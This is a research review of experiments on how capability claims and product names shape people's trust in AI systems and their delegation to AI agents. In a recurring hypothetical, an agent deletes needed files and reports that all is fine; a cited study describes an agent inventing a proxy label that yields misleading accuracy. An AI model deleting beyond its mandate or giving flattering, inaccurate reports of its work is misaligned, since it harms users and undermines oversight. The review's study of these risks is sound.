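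Dzindolet and her colleagues explained the drop with the "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly. Someone who expects perfection notices each error and remembers it. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), later research separated this expectation into the belief that automation performs very well and the belief that it either works perfectly or not at all. Only people with the all-or-nothing belief lost more trust after errors. After an agent makes a mistake, users who take "PhD-level" to mean "never wrong" might therefore give up on it, while those who take it to mean "very good" might keep relying on it.

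Other experiments from the period also suggest that descriptions of a machine matter most when people first use it. Spain describes a 2008 study by Mayer, who gave people high, low or ordinary expectations of an automated warehouse system. People with high expectations relied on the system more than people with low ones, but only during the first session. In Merritt and Ilgen's 2008 study, people's trust depended more on how they perceived the machine than on how it performed.

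Spain then ran his own experiment, in which 115 people looked for military targets in radar images with an aid described as an expert or a novice. The label affected how much they trusted the aid and how often they followed it, particularly when the images were poor. It is harder to check advice against a blurred image, so people have little to go on except the advice and what they have heard about its source. People with the "expert" aid were also more likely to report targets that were not there.

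Evidence on whether people initially favour machines has become less consistent. In a 2019 experiment, *Who's the real expert here*, participants chose routes for a military convoy threatened by roadside bombs. They trusted a human adviser more than an automated one unless the machine's credentials were far better. In 2023, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tried to resolve contradictory findings in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* by comparing advisers described as an AI, an expert or a novice. An expert label may therefore have to overcome distrust of machines in some settings, while in others it adds to existing trust.

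A label should lose its effect sooner when people see errors sooner. On average, a machine that is right 70% of the time makes its first mistake after about three trials, and one that is right 90% of the time makes it after ten. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, the first harmful one comes after 1,000 actions on average, and the user may not notice it. An expert-level claim that is nearly true could therefore influence people for much longer than one that is obviously false.

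### Driver assistance under different names

Car companies give their driving software names that imply competence, though they rarely call a car an expert. Several sell Level 2 systems, which control both steering and speed but require the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over at once. Tesla calls its system Autopilot, a name that has featured in legal action against the company.

*What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit. Interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked what would be safe to do while a Level 2 system was operating. Each driver answered questions about two of five systems: Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura. The interviewers did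 not mention the brands or describe the systems (*Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game*, The Truth About Cars, 2019).

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other automated systems named. More drivers also thought it would be safe to read, text or look at the scenery with Autopilot than with the other systems. Few thought they could take a nap, but the share was 6% for Autopilot and 3% for the other systems, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*.

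About 800 drivers answered for each name, so the gap of at least 15 percentage points on taking hands off the wheel is too large to be chance. The drivers' answers also didn't match how the systems worked. Super Cruise, which was designed to allow hands-free driving, was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel. It used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Yet drivers were most likely to approve of hands-free driving in a system that required hands on the wheel.

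Still, the survey can't show how much of the difference came from the word "Autopilot" itself. Many drivers must have recognised the name as Tesla's even though the interviewers didn't mention the company, so their answers could reflect news stories, videos or Elon Musk's promises. The survey also measured beliefs, and a driver who thinks it is safe to let go of the wheel may still hold on to it.

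An earlier survey by AAA, the American motoring association, is weaker evidence about names. *What's In A Name* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey had no plainer name for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have expected less from something called "steering support".

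AAA's research foundation then ran an experiment with invented names, which had no existing reputation to influence people. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) introduced participants to the same Level 2 system under one of two names before they drove the same vehicle. The study had 90 participants, according to an AAA press release reprinted by Sky 96.3 as *AAA cautions Consumers to not buy the Hype*. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received an upbeat briefing about what it could do. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received a briefing that put more emphasis on its limits. Singer and Jenness gave both groups questionnaires before and after the drive and recorded how they drove.

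AAA (2020) concluded that information stressing a system's convenience and ability while playing down its limits can inflate people's expectations of it. Because everyone drove with the same system, its real ability can't explain the difference between the groups. But the name and the briefing changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and it resembles a full marketing campaign more than a change of name. The groups were also small. With 45 people in each, two percentages near 50% have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

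InsideEVs argued that a system's abilities and limits become clear once people start to use it. Madhavan and Wiegmann's results support this for machines that make frequent, visible mistakes. A driver whose car drifts towards the kerb every morning will soon learn to hold the wheel. But if the car handles the same road perfectly for a year and then fails to detect a stationary truck, the year without mistakes will have led the driver to trust it too much.

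### What carries over to AI agents?

Automation bias probably carries over to AI agents, because its likely causes don't depend on the kind of machine. People have limited attention, and they make less effort when something else seems to be responsible for the task. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the concept to modern AI in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to control a system.

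The kind of error a user makes will depend on the permission setting. When an agent asks before each command, a user who approves a harmful one makes a commission error, like a student who presses the wrong button because the aid advised it. Under auto-approve, the user has to notice the harm without a prompt, as the students had to notice a gauge reading that the aid didn't flag.

The pedigree experiments suggest that an expert-level claim should have the most effect on new users and on tasks they can't judge for themselves, and that the effect will fade if users see the agent fail. But Madhavan and Wiegmann's "expert" was an expert at the task participants were doing, so every wrong answer counted against the label. "PhD-level" usually refers to skill at work other than the task the user delegates. A programmer whose agent misfiles a document may not see the mistake as evidence against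 its skill in mathematics, and could go on believing the claim.

Users of AI agents also start with different expectations. The students in Dzindolet's experiments were new to the aid they used, whereas most people who install an agent today have already seen a chatbot get something wrong. Agent users' trust may therefore start lower and fall less after an error. Experiments that vary the description of a language model can test this directly.

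None of these older experiments measured how much authority people would give a machine. Participants could follow or ignore its advice, but they didn't decide what it could do without asking them. The IIHS question about taking hands off the wheel comes closest, because a driver who lets go leaves the steering to the car. But the driver can take the wheel back in a second, and their own safety gives them an obvious reason to do so when needed.

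Drivers can see the road the whole time, even if they don't always look. The students in Skitka's simulator had gauges that were always right and didn't depend on the aid. The user of an agent may have better records than either, including a log of every command and a backup of the files, but has to go and read them. Most users see a summary, usually written by the model that did the work. If the agent reports that it has removed 40 unused files and that all the tests pass, the programmer may see nothing wrong until someone needs last year's invoices, which were among the 40.

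## Do capability claims change how people judge and use a model?

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 American adults one of six language models and described it falsely to two thirds of them. Participants rated the model before and after working with it, so the experiment shows both the effect of a description and whether use changes that effect.

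### One model, three descriptions

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, 3.5 and 4. Each family had a bottom, middle and top model, ranked by public benchmarks. Before starting work, each participant saw a web page about one model. It gave the model's name, release year and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of the other two models in its family. Participants had to pass a three-question check on the page. A chat window then opened, which could run the model on the page or either of the other two.

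| Model the person used | Page described the bottom model | Page described the middle model | Page described the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Someone who read about GPT-5 and then chatted with GPT-3.5, for example, was "oversold". The researchers assigned nine people to each combination of described and actual model in each model family, so 54 participants were oversold, 54 were matched and 54 were undersold.

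All participants did the same three tasks in the same order, spending at least five minutes on each, and the best entry for each task won $10. They first had the chatbot generate an image as close as possible to a target picture. Next, they wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture. Finally, they turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW.

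Before and after the session, participants rated how intelligent the model seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and how useful and easy to use it was on a scale from 1 to 5. After each task, they reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The researchers also logged how participants typed and had GPT-5 grade the finished work.

### What the description changed before use

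Before using the model, oversold participants rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 5.33 for matched participants and 4.79 for undersold participants. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups is 0.66 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen undersold participant about 68% of the time. These two groups differed less in how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be (4.21 against 3.96).

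The undersold group's ratings were 0.54 points below the matched group's, while the oversold group's were only 0.13 points above, which could easily be chance. The difference in size between these two gaps is probably noise, because the design of the experiment makes a real difference very unlikely. Nobody had used a model yet, so the ratings could depend only on the page. Two thirds of the undersold group saw the page for a bottom model, and one third saw the page for a middle one. The matched group saw the bottom, middle and top pages equally often. Two thirds of the oversold group saw the page for a top model, and one third saw the page for a middle one. Moving from undersold to matched, or from matched to oversold, therefore switches a third of the group from the bottom page to the top page, so both moves should change the ratings by the same amount.

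The numbers are more useful for comparing the pages themselves. If the 0.67-point difference between the oversold and undersold groups comes from swapping two thirds of the pages, the top page must have raised ratings by about one point over the bottom page. That is a sizeable effect for a short web page, but some of it may come from the model names, since many participants would already have heard that GPT-5 was better than GPT-3.5.

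Every group in the experiment saw a page, so the results can't show whether a flattering description raises people's opinion of a model above what it would be without one. That effect matters most for an expert-level claim.

The paper's account of the procedure also puts the first questionnaire before the web page, which would mean the page couldn't have affected the answers. This is probably a slip, because everything else in the paper treats the answers as a response to the page, and randomly assigned groups would differ this much by chance only about once in 1,000 experiments.

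The effect of the page did not vary reliably with how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they felt with them.

### What remained after use

After the three tasks, participants who had read a description that oversold the model thought less of it than before, and those who had read one that undersold it thought more of it. The further the description was from the truth, the more people revised their opinion. Participants who had read an accurate description also came away slightly less impressed.

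Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. They don't give the average ratings after use or a significance test for the remaining gap, so its size is unknown. Any remaining gap would still be notable, because accurate ratings would have been higher in the undersold group, where two thirds had just worked with a top model, than in the oversold group, where two thirds had just worked with a bottom one.

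Whether the model had met people's expectations and whether they had become more confident about doing the tasks with it predicted how their opinions of it changed, but the quality of the finished work did not. An increase of one standard deviation in expectations met was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in opinion. Some of that link is unsurprising, because someone who has just reported disappointment with a model will probably also rate it lower. The lack of a link with quality is more interesting, but it may partly reflect poor measurement. Human graders agreed only weakly about which entries were better (an average correlation of 0.30), and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly.

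If the result holds for agents, a user's opinion after a week of work may be a poor measure of how well the agent performed. A competent agent could disappoint a programmer who expected a genius and impress one who expected little.

### Prompts, copying and quality

The groups also used the model differently, mainly on the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, paused less between them, and more often gave bare commands such as "Try again". Undersold participants wrote fewer and longer messages, which more often built on the model's ideas. The differences were weaker or inconsistent on the other two tasks. Because the acronym task always came last, the differences may have grown with time, or they may depend on how open-ended the task was.

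Oversold participants also submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording. The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1 by counting how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. Similarity averaged 0.32 in the oversold group, 0.17 in the undersold group and 0.15 in the matched group. This looks like increased reliance, since people who expect a clever model may see less need to improve on its jokes.

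Differences in model quality could also explain these results. Two thirds of the oversold group used a bottom model and none used a top one, and Morabito and colleagues report no adjustment for this when they compare behaviour. Someone whose chatbot keeps making weak jokes will probably type "Something funnier" regardless of what the web page promised. The similarity score could also depend on the model, because a short reply containing one acronym is closer to that acronym than a long list that includes it. A fairer test would use only the 54 people with middle models, who were split evenly among the three groups.

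The quality of people's work depended more on the model they used than on how the page described it. Each step up in the model raised their scores by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from underselling the model to matching it or from matching it to overselling it, raised them by 0.14. The reported figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.11 to 0.38 for that second effect, so it could be chance, but the experiment can't rule out that descriptions affect quality a little.

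Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. When people decide whether to accept advice, trusting the model too much leads directly to wrong answers. When people ask a model to write text, they can trust it too much and still get the same text, because the model writes it however they ask. Granting an agent authority is more like accepting advice, because the user's decision determines what the agent can do.

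No participant made such a decision. The models could only chat, and a poor result cost people at most their chance of a $10 bonus. The newest models dated from 2025, and the experiment took one session. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks, so two or three of the 51 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by chance alone. The gap in perceived intelligence would survive a correction, but the gap in expected usefulness (p = 0.029) might not.

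### Claims about accuracy

An earlier experiment did include people who received no claim. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and the rest had read nothing about its accuracy. The claims were true even though everyone saw the same predictions, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies that made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

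People switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. So a high accuracy claim can make people rely on a model more than they would without one. The stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Paying them ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

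Halfway through, participants saw how many of the first 20 predictions they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. In the second half, the model's stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. The typical difference between the groups fell by about half; the percentage fell further because it is a squared measure.

Some of the remaining effect was reasonable. A model with 90% accuracy would get 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% gives people little reason to reject a figure from a much larger test. But the claim also influenced people who had good reason to reject it. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, some saw the model get only 55% of 20 predictions right. A model with 90% accuracy would do that badly only about once in 17,000 tries. Yet among the people who saw this score, those who had read that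 the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 50%.

The effect disappeared in one case. When Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, people who saw the model get 55% right no longer behaved differently depending on which figure they were given. The difference remained among people who saw a perfect score, although a perfect score is a good reason to follow a model whatever its stated accuracy.

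Their data also suggest that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had scored higher. An expert-level claim encourages users to make a similar comparison before they see any score. A programmer without a doctorate who reads "PhD-level" may conclude that the agent would spot mistakes they would miss.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller effect in a harder task. People used a detector to help them tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. The detector was either 60% or 90% accurate, and a sentence above each picture gave its accuracy as 60% or 90%, sometimes falsely.

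| True accuracy | Agreement when the stated accuracy was 60% | Agreement when the stated accuracy was 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Agreement was three or four percentage points higher with the higher claim, but with 50 people in each group, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. People who read the true claim that the detector was 90% accurate got 65% of the faces right, though they could have got about 90% right by copying its answers.

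Boyd and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that people notice how accurate a system is when nobody shows them the correct answers. Participants agreed with the better detector about six points more often, whatever its stated accuracy, and Boyd and colleagues argue from this that people can sense a detector's quality for themselves. But most of that difference may have another cause. Without help, participants classified about 57% of the faces correctly. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the detector completely would still agree with the better one about four points more often, because answers that are right more often than not will match a more accurate detector more often.

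*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in its predictions did. But understanding an accuracy figure may not be enough to use it well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), explaining accuracy with familiar analogies helped people understand it better but did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

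### Claims about motives and roles

Descriptions that don't mention ability can also affect trust. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested this with 310 people who talked to a mental-health chatbot. Beforehand, each participant read that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives or would try to manipulate them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

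Half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3. After about 30 minutes, they rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7 if they had read that it was caring, 4.59 if they had read that it had no motives and 3.81 if they had read that it was manipulative. Describing the chatbot as caring also improved people's opinion of its ability. They rated its effectiveness at giving mental-health advice at 4.52, compared with 3.65 when it was described as having no motives.

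The other half talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the descriptions had no effect on trust or perceived effectiveness in this group. Trust was around 2 out of 7 whatever people had read, because ELIZA repeated itself and often made no sense. People can evidently reject a description when the product's replies clearly contradict it. Today's models seldom fail so plainly, so people are more likely to still believe a generous description after the first conversation.

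Product names such as "Claude Cowork" suggest a role more than a level of skill, but a role can also affect how people judge and use a model. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. In a second experiment, with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. None of the videos claimed that a model was an expert, so the experiments didn't directly test the effect of expert-level claims.

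### A "superhuman" opponent

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) tested a claim stronger than "PhD-level" by telling simulated players of the strategy game StarCraft II that their computer opponent was superhuman. Google's Gemini played novices and experts with written personalities and rated the opponent in each role. When these characters learned that the opponent was superhuman, the novices' trust rose from 2.45 to 4.50 out of 5 and the experts' from 1.70 to 4.35.

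The researchers also ran a study with 32 real people. Novices who knew they were facing a superhuman opponent rated their trust in it at 4.80 on average, compared with 3.50 for novices who faced one without knowing. Experts also trusted it more when they knew (4.60 versus 3.25), but players of intermediate skill trusted it less (3.00 versus 3.75). Some players didn't face a superhuman opponent, and the 32 people were split across nine groups, so each average comes from only a few people. Chua and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences.

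The simulated players also rated the opponent as much fairer when they knew it was superhuman, while real players at every skill level rated it as less fair. Gemini's responses are therefore a poor substitute for human ones here. This weakens Chua and colleagues' evidence about a personal assistant with advanced abilities, which is much closer to an AI agent, because they report results for it only from simulated users.

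Even the human results are hard to apply to agents, because trust in this study meant willingness to play again or to learn from the opponent's advice. A player can trust a superhuman opponent in that sense without giving it access to their files.

### Does experience remove the effect?

The experiments with people suggest that a capability claim moderately affects what they believe about a model before use and has a smaller effect on what they do. A top model's description raised its perceived intelligence by about one point out of seven. A high accuracy figure made people follow a model more often, but explained only a few percent of the differences in how often they did so. If "PhD-level" works similarly, it will make many users somewhat more optimistic, but other causes will explain most of the variation in their behaviour.

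Experience usually weakens the effect, at a speed that depends on what people can see. Yin's participants received an exact score after 20 predictions, and the effect on switching then fell by about half. Morabito's participants had to judge the model from their own chats, and an unknown part of the gap remained. People who talked to the "caring" chatbot still trusted it more after half an hour, though the conversation gave them little way to test its motives. In the older baggage-screening experiments, participants saw many errors, and the "expert" label eventually backfired.

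Agents rarely come with anything like Yin's feedback screen. A programmer whose agent deletes 40 files, for example, isn't told that it was right about 36 of them. "PhD-level" is also too vague for users to compare with their experience, as they could with an accuracy figure.

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so the effect of a claim after weeks of use is unknown. It could fade almost completely for someone who uses one model for the same work every day. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which gave users about two months to learn one model's weaknesses before the company made new claims about the next one.

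## Does belief in a model's ability lead people to delegate more?

A capability claim can affect an agent's authority only if people act on what they believe about the model. In the standard account from automation research, people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves and delegate when their trust is greater. For example, a programmer who thinks the agent is better than they are at spotting unused files will let it decide which ones to delete.

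If this account is right, calling an agent "PhD-level" could increase delegation by raising the programmer's opinion of the agent and by lowering their opinion of their own ability. But people may also delegate to an agent they think poorly of, if they think even less of their own ability.

### Trust and self-confidence

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied delegation and people's confidence in both an AI and themselves, using 240 American adults. Participants checked sentences for grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten questions for each task. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants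 also repeatedly estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

People's belief in the AI and their self-confidence both predicted whether they delegated. In the statistical model that includes both ratings, ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would do so about 55% of the time with the increase in belief, and about 46% of the time with the increase in self-confidence.

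This supports the standard account, but Biswas and colleagues measured people's beliefs rather than assigning them, so some other difference between people could explain both a high opinion of the AI and a habit of delegating to it. The most obvious candidate is general trust in automation, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for it.

The experiment also tested whether people's opinion of an AI at one task affects what they expect of it at another, which matters for a claim like "PhD-level". Participants whose belief in the AI was ten points stronger at the end of one task began the next with belief about three points stronger. In a simpler analysis the figure is four points, but that may partly reflect some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything. Someone impressed by the AI's answers about pictures would therefore expect too much of it on grammar, where it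 did worse than chance.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence about its performance on another. The participants' slow learning is harder to justify. After each answer, they changed their estimates by only about half as much as the evidence warranted, given how firmly they had held their earlier beliefs.

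These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a claim about one subject might affect delegation in another. Suppose a headline raises a user's belief in a model's mathematical ability by ten points, and three of those points carry over to filing. A user who would have delegated the filing half the time would now do so about 51% of the time, so a ten-point change in belief about one task changes delegation of the other by only about one point. The real effect could be larger, because "PhD-level" suggests general ability and a headline comes without the steady feedback that participants received.

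### Following wrong answers

People who trust AI more are also more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call uncritically adopting an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

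In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

| Situation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

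Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half the questions, so the last two rows include many answers they worked out alone. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher also had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so the result can't show that trust came first. Someone who has just copied several of the chatbot's answers, unaware that any were wrong, may report more trust as a result.

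Trust may not be the main reason people follow wrong answers from AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) lists two other possibilities that remain open: having an answer ready may make it feel easier to commit to one, and fluent text may suppress the doubt that would normally make people pause. Neither requires a high opinion of the model, so a claim of expert-level ability might make little difference to people who follow AI for these reasons.

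Another of the Wharton experiments, with 450 people, tested whether people become more careful when mistakes cost them money. Some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for everyone else, but still followed more than half. Because they received both payment and feedback, either could be responsible for the difference.

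Experts in their own field can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. When it was wrong, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. Too little reliance was more common than too much, though both were rare. Accuracy rose from 43% for first answers to 82% for final ones.

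The trivia players had several protections that the Wharton participants lacked. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, they could discuss it, and they often saw two agents disagree. They also knew a lot about trivia. When they had no answer or weren't confident in one, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, much as the standard account predicts. That answer was right in 73% of those cases.

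Disagreement between agents protected players less when one agent shared their mistake. When one AI teammate confirmed a human's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A programmer who already thinks a folder is junk may be just as easily convinced by an agent that agrees.

### When people know how good a system is

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether information about ability changes how often people delegate. Its 330 participants judged pictures of skin for signs of cancer, decided on loan applications and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They could make each of 30 decisions themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

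Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the poor systems also had a high-accuracy label, much like models that score well on a benchmark and fail on real work. Another group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good systems with certainty.

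The value of a high label therefore depended on how many poor systems were available. When there were three poor systems, seven of the eight systems with high labels were good, but when there were nine, only one of four was. A user who reads an impressive benchmark score has the same problem, and usually doesn't know how many other models with similar scores turned out to be poor.

Accuracy labels helped people choose better systems but had no detectable effect on how often they delegated. Expert-level claims might similarly influence which agent a programmer installs more than how freely they let it act. But the experiment can't rule out an effect on delegation. When only three systems were poor, the results are compatible with any change in the odds of delegating, from a one-third fall to a nearly fivefold rise.

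Complete information increased delegation. With nine poor systems and one good one, people delegated about 33% of decisions when they saw only names or accuracy labels, and 57.7% when complete information let them identify the good system. Much of this rise was sensible, because delegating had become much more likely to succeed.

It is more surprising that the figure stopped at 57.7%. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so almost everyone would have done better by always using the system that was right 90% of the time. Participants lost an average of 147 coins by not doing so, the value of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgment, want to stay in control or still distrust AI. The standard account can explain their reluctance if they overrate themselves, but if they simply want control,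 thinking better of the AI will not fully overcome that reluctance.

### Letting an AI act unseen

For all of the Wharton questions and half of the trivia game, people could read the AI's answer before using it. The other half of the trivia game was more like auto-approve. A moderator read a question aloud, and any player, including the AI teammates, could interrupt with an answer. Interrupting with a wrong answer could cost points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams didn't see an AI's answer before it interrupted, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game.

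People withdraw authority from an AI when they see it fail. An AI teammate's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. In one game, an AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout.

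But teams tended to mute an AI late. Gor and colleagues found that 73% of muting decisions came after the best moment and 18% came before it. People who rarely accepted a wrong answer they could read often let an AI act for too long when they couldn't read its answer. The best moment is a slightly unfair standard, because Gor and colleagues identified it using knowledge of the questions still to come, so a team that waits for evidence before muting an AI will nearly always look late. People who use agents have the same difficulty, and the evidence may be damage the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

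Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed something closer to ordinary agent use. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, spend 30 minutes using the same coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions.

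People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The researchers compared the two on the same five-point scale, from letting the agent run on its own to full human involvement. The 12 people with less data-science experience overstated their involvement by about one point on average, and seven of them did less than they had said. The eight experts were about right on average. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the questions asked about people's usual work, while the job in the study was unfamiliar. The mismatch is still a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how closely they supervise their agents.

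People who trusted AI more also didn't produce more complete or valid notebooks (the files containing their code and results), though they finished the session more confident in the result, more engaged and more satisfied. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so Ma and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link. People with more expertise also tended to trust AI more in this group, which makes the effects of trust and expertise hard to separate.

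Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained the same error, and none of the people who submitted them noticed it. The data did not show who had left, so the agent had to invent a stand-in, such as counting anyone with long hours and few meetings as having left. It then trained a model to "predict" who had left from the same information. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts real departures. Only 15 notebooks contained a trained model, so the error affected nearly three quarters of those that could have had it. Four of the 11 people who missed it were experts.

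One designer had the lowest trust in AI of anyone in the study but still delegated much of the work, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." This fits the standard account, because the designer had little trust in the agent but even less confidence in doing the job alone. It is harder to reconcile with the theory that claims of expert-level ability lead people to delegate, since the designer delegated without being convinced that the agent was an expert.

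### Why granting permission is different

People can usually see an answer before they accept it, but when they grant an agent permission, they agree to actions it has not yet chosen, and the permission sometimes lasts for weeks. For example, a programmer who lets an agent delete anything in a folder, instead of approving each deletion, may also be permitting it to delete files the programmer has forgotten are there.

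The standard account also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. It compares only the user's ability with the agent's, so it predicts the same choice whether the agent is sorting holiday photos or paying suppliers. But someone can reasonably refuse to let an agent make payments alone, even if they think it is more accurate than they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report that scope, risk, the task and the environment all influence their permission decisions.

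Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but 22% of requests about finance. Everyone judged the same imaginary assistant, so the sensitivity of the data probably explains this gap better than beliefs about the assistant's skill.

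People also granted access that they didn't think the assistant needed. Before answering the permission questions, participants picked out the data they considered necessary for each job. When they had correctly judged something unnecessary and the assistant asked for it anyway, they still shared it about 38% of the time, compared with 78% when they had wrongly judged it necessary. Beliefs about what the job required therefore had a large effect on permissions.

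In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant mistakenly asked for data it did not need. 17.2% of participants never chose "always share" on the 15 ordinary questions, compared with 25.6% on the five with mistakes. This suggests that mistakes made people more cautious, but some of the rise would have happened anyway because people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the smaller set.

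The figures for refusals are more convincing. The share of participants who chose "never share", the strongest refusal, at least once rose from 68% to 78.8% when the assistant mistakenly asked for too much data, even though they had fewer chances to choose it. They may have been refusing to share the unnecessary data rather than punishing the assistant for asking. The study does not show whether someone who catches an agent in one mistake becomes stricter about its next reasonable request. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers had warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much.

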